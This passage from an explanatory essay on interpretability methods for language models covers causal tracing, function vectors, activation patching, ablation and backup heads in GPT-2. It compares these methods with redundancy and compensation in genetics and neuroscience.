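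The closest match to rescue with a gene from another species is Redwood Research's experiment that replaced attention patterns with simple rules. The rules could fail as substitutes, and for induction heads they partly did.

### Causal tracing

The best-known restoration experiment on language models damages the input instead of a component. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and they save every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails to predict "Seattle". The third run starts with the same noise, but they restore the state from the clean run at one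 token and one layer, then let the model continue.

If *P* is the probability of the right answer, then

total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted),

indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted).

The average total effect across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half.

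States at the last token of the prompt in the final layers also had large effects, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. The model computes its prediction from the final-layer state at that token alone, so restoring that state always recovers the clean answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a different type of network, likewise calls a large effect there natural, because restoring a late state restores most of the clean computation. A single map of causal effects can therefore include this guaranteed result alongside results for states that could easily have failed to restore the answer.

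The result at layer 15 is informative because the answer partly returned while most of the network remained corrupted. But the saved state contains everything that earlier layers had computed about the Space Needle, so the recovery does not show that layer 15 stores the fact. In a more specific experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that these states help mainly through the MLP blocks above them.

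*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right, and reports each recovery as a percentage of the total effect. Restoring one attention or MLP layer has little effect, so the experimenters restore several neighbouring layers at once. This makes the effect easier to detect, but restoring more layers also comes closer to simply undoing the damage.

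### Carrying a task into another prompt

Inserting a state from a different prompt is a more demanding test, because it cannot simply restore the network's original state. Todd, Li and colleagues tried this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), using tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt for antonyms lists pairs of opposites and ends with a new word, and the model has to supply its opposite.

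"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" ran a model on many prompts containing examples of one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. It then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was, and replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average from the unshuffled prompts. It kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer, averaged over many tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these were 10 of the 448 heads. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector, which the paper added to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

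| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, counting only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of X 67.7 per cent of the time with the vector and 0.3 per cent without it.

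The vector is an average over prompts with many different questions, so it is very unlikely to contain the answer to each new one. It also stopped working when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process it. Both facts support their conclusion that the vector specifies which task the model should perform. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method from example-based prompts to other kinds of task prompt.

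But a prompt with shuffled examples or no examples doesn't specify a different task, so the vector only has to supply the missing one. It might not override a prompt that clearly specifies another task.

### Repair without transfer

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested attention heads under that harder condition in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). The tasks covered five families: arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times.

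For each model and task family, Quirke zeroed one head at a time, looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on that family more than on any other, and combined the best five. A simple classifier could usually identify the task family from these heads' outputs. This is weak evidence about these heads in particular, because random heads from the same layers were at least as informative.

Next came a partial restoration. Quirke zeroed the heads at every token and put back their original outputs only in the prompt or only in the answer. The measure was

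recovery = (damage from ablation − damage remaining after restoration) / damage from ablation.

Last, Quirke copied a head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation into a similar prompt that asks for the opposite one. If the head carries the instruction to add, a model that reads a subtraction question should now add. Three controls help to interpret the result:

- In the same-computation control, both prompts ask for the same operation but differ in wording or content, so there is no new operation to transfer.
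- In the same-answer control, the prompts ask for different operations that have the same answer.
- In the same-prompt control, the prompt receives its own activations. This is the exact restoration that proves nothing about the head, but it is useful here as a check that the software works.

The clock-time questions in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which made that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The drop on any other family of questions was at most 0.486 nats. The leading head is in the model's first layer. Restoring its output in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it in the answer repaired 6%. The head therefore has its effect while the model reads the question.

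Quirke then moved this head's output from a question about adding hours to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. This rise alone does not show that the patch transferred addition, because the source answer's log-probability rose by 1.338 nats in the same-computation control, where the operation did not change. Answers that were impossible or in the wrong format also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved the general context of the source prompt, not the operation.

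This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it can read only the tokens and their positions. Replacing its output throughout the prompt is therefore a little like replacing some of the words, which would favour the source prompt's answer even if the head played no part in addition.

Other heads failed in different ways.

| Model and task | Component | Damage repaired in the prompt | Change in the source answer (nats) |
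|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Best five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparison | Best five heads | 0.83 | +0.088 |

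Layers are numbered from 0, and some of the recovery figures come from restoring only the second half of the prompt. Five of the eight patches did almost nothing or made the source answer less likely. In the comparison task for Mistral, the single head raised the source answer relative to the right one by 0.236 nats, but the corresponding control raised it by 0.279. So the heads could repair most of the damage in their own prompt without transferring the requested computation to another prompt.

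Quirke also amplified a subspace of one head's output in Qwen that seemed to encode comparisons such as largest and smallest. This raised the source answer by up to 0.222 nats, and amplifying it more had a larger effect. But it changed no answers on a set of close questions, where a small push should have been enough, and the same-answer controls moved about as much. Such a dose response shows that the subspace influences the output, but not that it selects the operation.

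### How much the failed transfers prove

A failed transfer means little unless the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, a function vector raised Qwen's success on an underspecified comparison task from 26.7 to 80 per cent. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero with the same vector.

The second positive control used small two-layer transformers trained to add and subtract while keeping only the last digit. Quirke trained three from different random weights, and all learned the task perfectly. Only one developed a compact state in the residual stream that carried the choice of operation. In that network, adding the direction for the other operation raised the rate at which the network switched to that operation from 4 to 94 per cent. The best random direction of the same size reached 33 per cent.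 The other two networks had no strong state of this kind, so they could not be used to test the method.

Neither control closely matches the main experiment. One involves a prompt with missing instructions, and the other involves a residual-stream direction in a very small network. Quirke accepts that these controls do not show the method would detect an instruction carried by an attention head in a large model when the prompt conflicts with it. The failed transfers therefore do not prove that such an instruction is absent.

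Also, only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five families received the full transfer test. Each family had 25 questions in fixed templates, and many of the results for heads have no confidence intervals. MLP blocks and larger groups of components might carry the operation instead.

An extension to two-step arithmetic has better statistics. In Qwen, Quirke found a direction that clearly distinguished (*a* + *b*) × *c* from (*a* − *b*) × *c*, and added it while the model wrote its answer. The model never switched to the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true switching rate is below about 11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The result was the same when the second step was an addition. But for the multiplication form, the intervention barely affected the output one way, and Quirke had no positive control at the same layer. An attempt to repeat the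 experiment in Llama failed its preliminary checks.

The study establishes that successful repair within one prompt is poor evidence for what a head represents. But a head may still have a role when its state fails to transfer, just as the tubeworm gene may be useful in the tubeworm even though it failed in the fly. A head might be essential for reading clock times without carrying a signal that means "add". Transfer is the right test for whether it carries that signal, but repair within one prompt is enough evidence that it is essential.

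### A rescue for Mary and John

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which steer the name movers away from "John", would be good candidates for an informative rescue. Suppose the hypothesis is that their signal marks the position of the name to ignore, in this case the second in the list. The experimenter could replace these heads' outputs with averages, then supply their outputs from "When Anna and Peter went to the office, Peter gave a book to". The names differ, but the repeated name is still the second in the list, so the preference for "Mary" should return. Outputs from a sentence that repeats "Anna" should make the model prefer "John". If the outputs from both sentences restored the preference for "Mary", the position could not be what mattered, and the outputs might only be undoing some general harm from the ablation. If neither did, the signal might depend on the names themselves.

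The same plan would work less well for the name movers, because removing them from GPT-2 small does little damage, so there is little to repair. Falkow's criteria have this limit too. *Beyond Paralogs*, a review of redundancy in bacteria, describes a growing number of genes that play important roles in disease but don't meet the criteria, often because other genes can do the same job.

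## What happens to these tests when components are redundant?

Geneticists have deleted the roughly 6,000 genes of baker's yeast one at a time. According to the review *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*, about 1,000 are essential, and the cells can survive the loss of any one of the other 5,000 or so. A researcher who judged genes only by whether yeast survives without them would conclude that five in six are unnecessary.

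Redundancy explains part of this, because a second gene can sometimes perform the missing gene's function. But surviving a deletion does not prove redundancy. *From beer to breadboards*, another review, describes early screens in which every deletion measurably affected fitness and which genes were essential depended on the conditions. A surviving mutant may grow a little more slowly, or it may need the gene only in conditions the laboratory did not test. To show that two genes can replace each other, geneticists have to delete both.

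### Double mutants

Two mutations are synthetic lethal if a cell survives either one alone but dies when it has both. This is the extreme case of a genetic interaction, in which a double mutation has a different effect from what the two single mutations would predict. Costanzo and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, made more than 23 million double mutants of yeast. About 550,000 showed negative interactions, doing worse than expected, and about 350,000 showed positive ones, doing better. Together these were only about 4 per cent of the double mutants.

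The definition depends on what one expects from two mutations that do not interact. Suppose that one mutant grows at 0.9 times the normal rate and another at 0.8 times. The double mutant might grow at 0.72 (the product), at 0.70 (if the losses add up) or at 0.80 (if only the worse defect matters). Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, compared these rules with the yeast data. For pairs in which the healthier single mutant grew at 0.72 times the normal rate, the product rule had a median error of only 0.8 percentage points. The additive rule was 9.8 points too low, and the rule based on the worse defect was 16.8 points too high. With *W* for the growth rate relative to normal yeast, the interaction between mutations *x* and *y* is therefore

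interaction = *W*(*x* and *y*) − *W*(*x*) × *W*(*y*).

A strongly negative interaction suggests that the two genes provide alternative routes to the same result, while a positive one can mean that they belong to the same route. For example, if one mutation has already broken a protein complex, a second mutation in the same complex may do no further harm.

Experimenters can test for redundancy in a neural network by ablating two components together and comparing the damage with that from ablating each one separately. For a logit difference, one would naturally expect the joint effect to be the sum of the separate effects, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form only 10,296 pairs, so one could test them all. But ablating pairs will miss a function that any one of three heads can perform alone, just as ablating single heads misses a function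 that either of two heads can perform.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda found that noising and denoising can identify different components, and truth tables make it easier to see why. Suppose component B receives signals from A₁ and A₂. In the table, 1 means that a sender carries its clean signal and 0 means that it carries its corrupted one. B can depend on its senders in three ways: it needs both (AND), either one is enough (OR), or each adds its own share (ADDER).

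| A₁ | A₂ | B if AND | B if OR | B if ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising A₁ and denoising A₂ both produce the second row. The tests differ only in whether they start from the clean run in the first row (noising) or the corrupted run in the last row (denoising). A test detects a sender if changing that sender changes B.

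| Arrangement | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Detects either | Misses both |
| OR | Misses both | Detects either |
| ADDER | Detects either | Detects either |

In an OR gate, either of two senders is enough for the receiver to work. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works out what this implies for automatic circuit searches, most of which rely on noising. A search that removes connections one after another finds only one of the two senders. It removes the first sender it tests because the receiver still works without it, then keeps the second because the receiver now depends on it, so the order of the search determines which one is kept. A search that estimates the effect of each connection separately, with all the others intact, misses both senders.

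Such a search can still produce a circuit that performs the task perfectly. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every connection of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one connection of each OR gate. Keeping an OR gate's second sender therefore doesn't improve faithfulness, and a preference for small circuits favors dropping it.

Chen and colleagues propose running every search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but did little for OR gates. In the circuit for indirect object identification, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different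 functions, as expected if the labels are right.

The combined search also gave more consistent results when each method was run with 30 random seeds. Among circuits of 1,000 connections found by a method that learns which connections to keep, two circuits from the noising search differed on average by about 90 more connections than two from the combined search. Some of the variation between published circuits may therefore come from arbitrary choices between redundant parts.

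The labels are less reliable than the truth tables, because real connections have graded effects and the search has to apply a cutoff. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, it will include some ADDER connections that the other misses, and the method will label them AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping about the same number of connections in both searches. They also acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist. Suppose B works whenever at least two of its three senders do. Both tests miss all three senders, because noising one leaves two working, which is enough for B to work, while denoising one leaves B with only one working sender, which is too few.

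### Completeness

A circuit is complete if it includes all the parts that matter for the behaviour, including those that matter only when others fail. Wang and colleagues made this testable by requiring that, for any set of components *K* in the circuit *C*, *C* without *K* should behave like the full network *G* without *K*.

Suppose a circuit includes A₁ from an OR gate but omits A₂. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so its faithfulness is 100 per cent. The circuit is still incomplete, because removing A₁ destroys the behaviour in the circuit but not in the full network, where A₂ remains.

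Testing every possible *K* is impractical for a circuit of 26 heads, and a small sample of sets may give an unreliable result. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit from the network and measure how much performance falls. If the rest of the network can still do the task, the circuit has left out an alternative route. This test is quicker, but it shows only whether the circuit as a whole is necessary, not whether it responds to partial damage as the network does. It also cannot detect a missing part of an AND gate, because removing one part is enough to break the gate.

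### The name movers and their backups

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model is in the circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed GPT-2 small's three name mover heads and eight backup name mover heads, separately and together. They used a single sentence template, on which the intact network's logit difference averaged 2.57.

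| Heads zeroed | Sum of the drops from zeroing each head alone | Drop from zeroing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, or 11 per cent, although these heads normally copy "Mary" into the output. Removing the backups has a similarly small effect. Removing both groups lowers the logit difference by 1.9 times as much as expected from the eleven separate effects. Geneticists call this a negative interaction. Neither group would appear important if tested only on its own.

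The interaction is far from synthetic lethal, because the network keeps about half of its preference for the right name and is still 71 per cent accurate when all eleven heads are removed. Other components must therefore also support the answer.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact network | Contribution without the name movers |
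|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples, whether because they switch on or because they were already responding to the same information. But the contribution of the other 133 heads rises by slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the eight backups account for slightly less than half of the compensating change among the heads.

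### Searching for a backup

The name movers' backups are known only because Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and looked for what had changed. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general search, which they call conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The experimenter first chooses a set of components to remove, here the three name movers. The search then has four steps:

1. In the intact network, zero each of the other 141 heads in turn and record how the logits change.
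2. Zero the three name movers together and record the logits as a new baseline.
3. With the name movers still at zero, zero each of the 141 heads in turn and record the change from the new baseline.
4. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

With *S* for the removed set and *u* for a candidate head, the score is

score(*u*) = size of *u*'s effect without *S* − size of *u*'s effect with *S* present.

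A backup head should have a high score because its effect grows once the name movers are removed. An irrelevant head scores about zero because it has little effect before or after the removal. The subtraction is needed so that a head that is equally important before and after also scores about zero.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network. Changes to likely tokens therefore count most, and raising every logit equally gives an effect of zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The experimenter can calculate this without knowing the right answer. Apart from the intact run, the search runs the prompts 283 times, twice for each candidate and once for the new baseline.

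### Why the intact network may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that the usual scores for single components can fail to identify a backup. Their proof uses a small example. Let a network's support for the right answer be

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*,

where *q* is 1 while the name movers are present and 0 when they are removed, and *b* is the backup's output. Both the backup and an irrelevant component normally have an output of 1, but nothing reads the irrelevant one.

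While *q* is 1, the support is 1 whatever the value of *b*, so the backup's gradient is zero and zeroing the backup has no effect. The same is true of the irrelevant component, which also has the same activation. No score based only on activation, gradient and ablation effect can therefore distinguish the two. Once the name movers are removed, *q* is 0 and the support equals *b*. Zeroing the backup then eliminates the support, while zeroing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

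The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so relations between components can still reveal a backup. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers in the intact network, and this recovered the known backups almost as well as CoAx did. Ranking heads by their attention to the indirect object worked slightly better than CoAx, but it requires knowing what a name mover does.

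### The interaction expansion

CoAx can also detect redundancy that pairs of ablations miss. Let δ be the change in the logits from an ablation. The interaction between *u* and another component *s* is

*I*(*u*, *s*) = δ(*u*, *s*) − δ(*u*) − δ(*s*),

which is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. The interaction of three components is what remains of their joint effect after one subtracts all the single effects and pairwise interactions. If the removed set contains *s* and *t*, the effect of then removing *u* is

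δ(*u* without *s* and *t*) = δ(*u*) + *I*(*u*, *s*) + *I*(*u*, *t*) + *I*(*u*, *s*, *t*).

Suppose any one of *u*, *s* and *t* is enough for the behaviour. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero. Removing all three destroys the behaviour, so the entire effect is in the three-way interaction. A screen of double ablations would miss all three, but CoAx would find *u* by removing *s* and *t* first.

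With three name movers, the expansion has seven interaction terms for each candidate. CoAx measures only their sum, which takes less computation than calculating each term separately, but positive and negative interactions can cancel.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking would score 0.5.

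| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact network | 0.93 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| CoAx after removing matched wrong heads instead | 0.40 |

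The last row is a demanding control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the behaviour, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. The high score therefore depends on removing the name movers, not just on disturbing the network by the same amount.

Pairwise interactions score nearly as well as CoAx, so the higher-order terms add little here. Because only 8 of the 141 heads are known backups, an AUC of 0.941 still allows many errors near the top of the ranking. On average, about eight heads not labelled as backups rank above a given known backup, and only four of the top eight heads are known backups. The other four may include backups that Wang and colleagues did not identify, but the label test counts them as errors.

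The comparison may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, and CoAx works the same way. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact network to make a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and copy names as name movers do, but contribute little to the answer. CoAx recovered these heads with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablations. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation made little difference, giving an AUC of 0.974 on the original list.

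### Completing the circuit

Finding the backups should make the circuit respond to damage more like the full network. Gong and colleagues tested this for one kind of damage, the loss of the name movers. They calculated

incompleteness = |drop in the full network − drop in the circuit|,

where each drop is the fall in the logit difference when the name movers are removed. For example, if the full network lost 0.3 and the circuit lost 0.8, incompleteness would be 0.5.

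| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| Plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| The circuit that Wang and colleagues described | 0.30 |
| Plus the top eight heads from CoAx | 0.24 |
| Plus the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers' removal | 0.18 |

CoAx halves the gap without using the names of the known backups. But the heads in the last row score best, and they include only one of those backups. This measure therefore has the same weakness as faithfulness scores, since a circuit can match the network's average response to one kind of damage without containing the heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

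Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight heads from CoAx, and compared the result with that of removing the name movers and the known backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. They describe this match as close, but using eight random heads instead of those from CoAx gave an average gap of 1.24, and the intact network's logit difference is only 2.57. The overall output probabilities are better evidence for CoAx, because removing its heads matched the known knockout much more closely than removing random heads did.

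Evidence from other cases is mixed. Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small by measuring how much each remaining head repaired the damage from removing a group. CoAx's scores correlated only weakly with the measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. They also applied the method to induction heads in eight other models. After they removed the four main induction heads, removing ten heads selected by CoAx did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, but more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five. CoAx also requires the experimenter to know which components to remove first, so it can extend a known circuit but not find one from scratch.

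### Patching measures contrast and ablation measures level

Patching and ablation can also give different results for redundant components because they measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simple model. Several carriers, which could be attention heads or MLP blocks, each contribute to a margin. The network gives one answer if the margin is positive and another if it is negative.

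Let *c*(A) and *c*(B) be one carrier's contributions on inputs A and B. Patching the carrier from A into B, and ablating it on B, change B's margin by

patching: *c*(A) − *c*(B),

ablation: −*c*(B).

Patching measures how much the carrier's contribution differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures how large that contribution is on one input. The contribution can differ greatly between the inputs but be small on the one used for ablation, or be large on that input but differ little between the two.

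Suppose only two carriers affect the margin. Each contributes +1.5 on A and −0.5 on B, so the margins are +3 and −1.

| Intervention | Margin on A | Margin on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −1 |
| Patch one carrier from the other input | +1 | +1 |
| Ablate one carrier | +1.5 | −0.5 |

Patching either carrier from A into B changes the margin from −1 to +1 and flips the answer. Ablating either one on B changes the margin to −0.5, which doesn't flip the answer. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that each carrier is sufficient to switch the answer to A's, but that neither is necessary for the answer on B.

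The margins are more informative than the answers. With A as the clean input, patching one carrier into B recovers 2 of the 4 points between the two runs, so each carrier supplies half of the contrast, as in an ADDER gate. Judged by the answers, the same carriers form an OR gate, because noising one on A leaves the margin at +1, which keeps the answer the same, while denoising one on B flips the answer. If B is the clean input instead, noising one carrier flips the answer and denoising one does not, so the carriers form an AND gate. The type of gate depends on the measure and on which prompt counts as clean, as well as on how the components are connected.

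Khemais's theorem applies to ablation that sets a contribution to zero. If the experimenter replaces the contribution with another value *r*, the margin on B changes by *r* − *c*(B). Patching is the case where *r* is the contribution on A. So the dispute between patching and ablation is partly the familiar question of which value to substitute for a component's contribution.

To check the result in a trained network, Khemais used a small transformer that looks up a value from a list of pairs. A marker determines whether it uses the displayed key directly or translates it first. Patching one MLP block flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases. Deleting the relevant directions from that block's weights still left 57 per cent of answers correct on the inputs that received the patch. This shows the difference between contrast and level, but it doesn't show what happens with several redundant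 carriers, because the search found only one component that was sufficient by itself. The ablation also did substantial damage, making 43 per cent of the answers wrong.

In the two-carrier example, each carrier contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, so nothing compensates when one is removed. Patching and ablation still disagree, which means disagreement alone is not evidence of self-repair.

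## Does a network compensate for damage as an animal does?

When an animal loses a part, its other parts respond, unlike the carriers in Khemais's model. These responses take from seconds to a lifetime, so an experimenter who looks too early or too late can reach the wrong conclusion about the damaged part.

| Time since the damage | Example | What changes | Nearest counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
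| Since before birth | Zebrafish with a mutated gene | Related genes become more active | Training from the start without the component |
| Hours to days | Zebra finches without a song region | Neurons downstream become active again | Further training after an ablation, at best |
| Seconds | Mice with one side of the motor cortex silenced | The other side restores the lost activity | Later components respond within the same run |

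### Mutants that look healthy

Compensation is one reason zebrafish mutants can look healthier than fish treated with a morpholino. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, compared the two for *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth. Embryos developed severe blood vessel defects when a morpholino blocked the gene's messenger RNA, but fish with a mutation in the gene had working blood vessels and were fertile.

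Side effects of the morpholino are an unlikely explanation here. As the review *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* points out, they should have harmed the mutants too, but the mutants resisted the morpholino. The mutants must have had another way to build blood vessels.

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied several zebrafish and mouse mutants in which a gene related to the damaged one had become more active. They found that the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA triggered this response. Many mutations put a premature stop signal into a gene's messenger RNA, and cells destroy RNA of this kind. Disabling a protein needed for the destruction eliminated the compensation, and injecting unstable RNA into healthy embryos produced it. Giving the mutants working messenger RNA for the missing protein did not reduce the response,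 which suggests that cells were not reacting to the protein's absence. Genes with a sequence similar to the mutated one were the most likely to respond.

They then deleted either the whole gene or the stretch of DNA that starts its transcription, so the cells made no RNA from it. Zebrafish with *egfl7* deleted this way had pronounced blood vessel defects. Two knockouts of one gene can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the animal needs it, much as zero ablation and mean ablation can for an attention head.

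Increased activity in a related gene doesn't prove that it is compensating for the missing one. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure* reports a direct test in zebrafish. Fish with a mutation in *bag3* have healthy hearts and muscles, and so do normal fish after a knockdown of the related gene *bag2*. Knocking down *bag2* in the *bag3* mutants causes severe heart and muscle defects. Conditional co-ablation uses the same reasoning to find backup heads.

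Compensation does not explain every healthy mutant. Another review, *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, attributes many of the mismatches to side effects of morpholinos and notes that compensation can be present in older fish but absent in younger ones.

### A song that comes back

A male zebra finch learns a single courtship song. A brain region called HVC generates the song's timing, and a smaller region, Nif, sends HVC excitatory input. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif on both sides of the brain with the drug muscimol. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but the song had degenerated into something like a young bird's babble. In other birds, they destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

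Rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, showed the same contrast. Muscimol in the motor cortex ruined their performance. But the experimenters later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it performed as well as ever.

Otchy and colleagues regard the acute result as misleading. They think Nif does not store the song, but HVC is adapted to excitation from Nif and cannot function properly when it is suddenly lost. To test this, they destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. The song was reliably back by the second day. Relearning is an unlikely explanation, because the birds with damage on both sides recovered their individual songs without singing in between. In a simulation, HVC's neurons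 could restore the sequence by becoming easier to excite.

Anderson and Sternberg draw the opposite lesson from such comparisons. An animal takes days or weeks to recover from a lesion, which gives other structures time to take over. They argue that a lesion with no lasting effect therefore shows only that the structure is not essential. For example, two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, an animal that loses one of them has only a temporary deficit, while an animal that loses both has a persistent one. A researcher who removed only one area and tested the animal only after it recovered would have missed that area's role.

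Other inputs to HVC might have taken over from Nif in the same way. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) destroyed Nif together with two other regions that excite HVC, and the song still deteriorated only temporarily. HVC also receives input from the thalamus, but this seems to matter for starting the song rather than completing it.

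That strongly supports Otchy and colleagues' account of where the song's sequence comes from. But Nif still contributes in a healthy bird. The acute experiment reveals that an HVC that has not yet adjusted needs Nif's excitation to work. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, made a similar point in an interview for *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015). He said that the brain operates on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of the picture.

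### Recovery within seconds

The fastest of the three examples comes from mice that plan a movement and must wait before making it. During the wait, the pattern of activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicts the movement. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found that this pattern survives brief, large-scale silencing of one hemisphere. It was disturbed on the silenced side but soon returned. After silencing on both sides, it had not returned by the end of the wait. Each hemisphere can therefore hold the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore it in the other. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the experiment as a model for interpretability research, because silencing both sides explained why the pattern recovered after silencing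 one.

A transformer cannot repair itself in quite this way, because it has no feedback within a single run. Later components can change what they add to the residual stream, but nothing can restore the output of an ablated head.

### A network with frozen weights

A network with fixed weights has no process like the one that restored HVC, so after an ablation it remains in a state like that of a finch in the first hour after muscimol.

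As in the finches, any ablation can therefore disable later components by removing an input they usually receive, which makes the ablated component look more important than it is. Mean ablation partly remedies this. It resembles what Otchy and colleagues simulated, because adding a constant to the input of a neuron with a threshold has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount.

Self-repair has the opposite effect, making the ablated component look less important. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace its history from the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model. They also found late MLP blocks that reduce the score of the leading answer.

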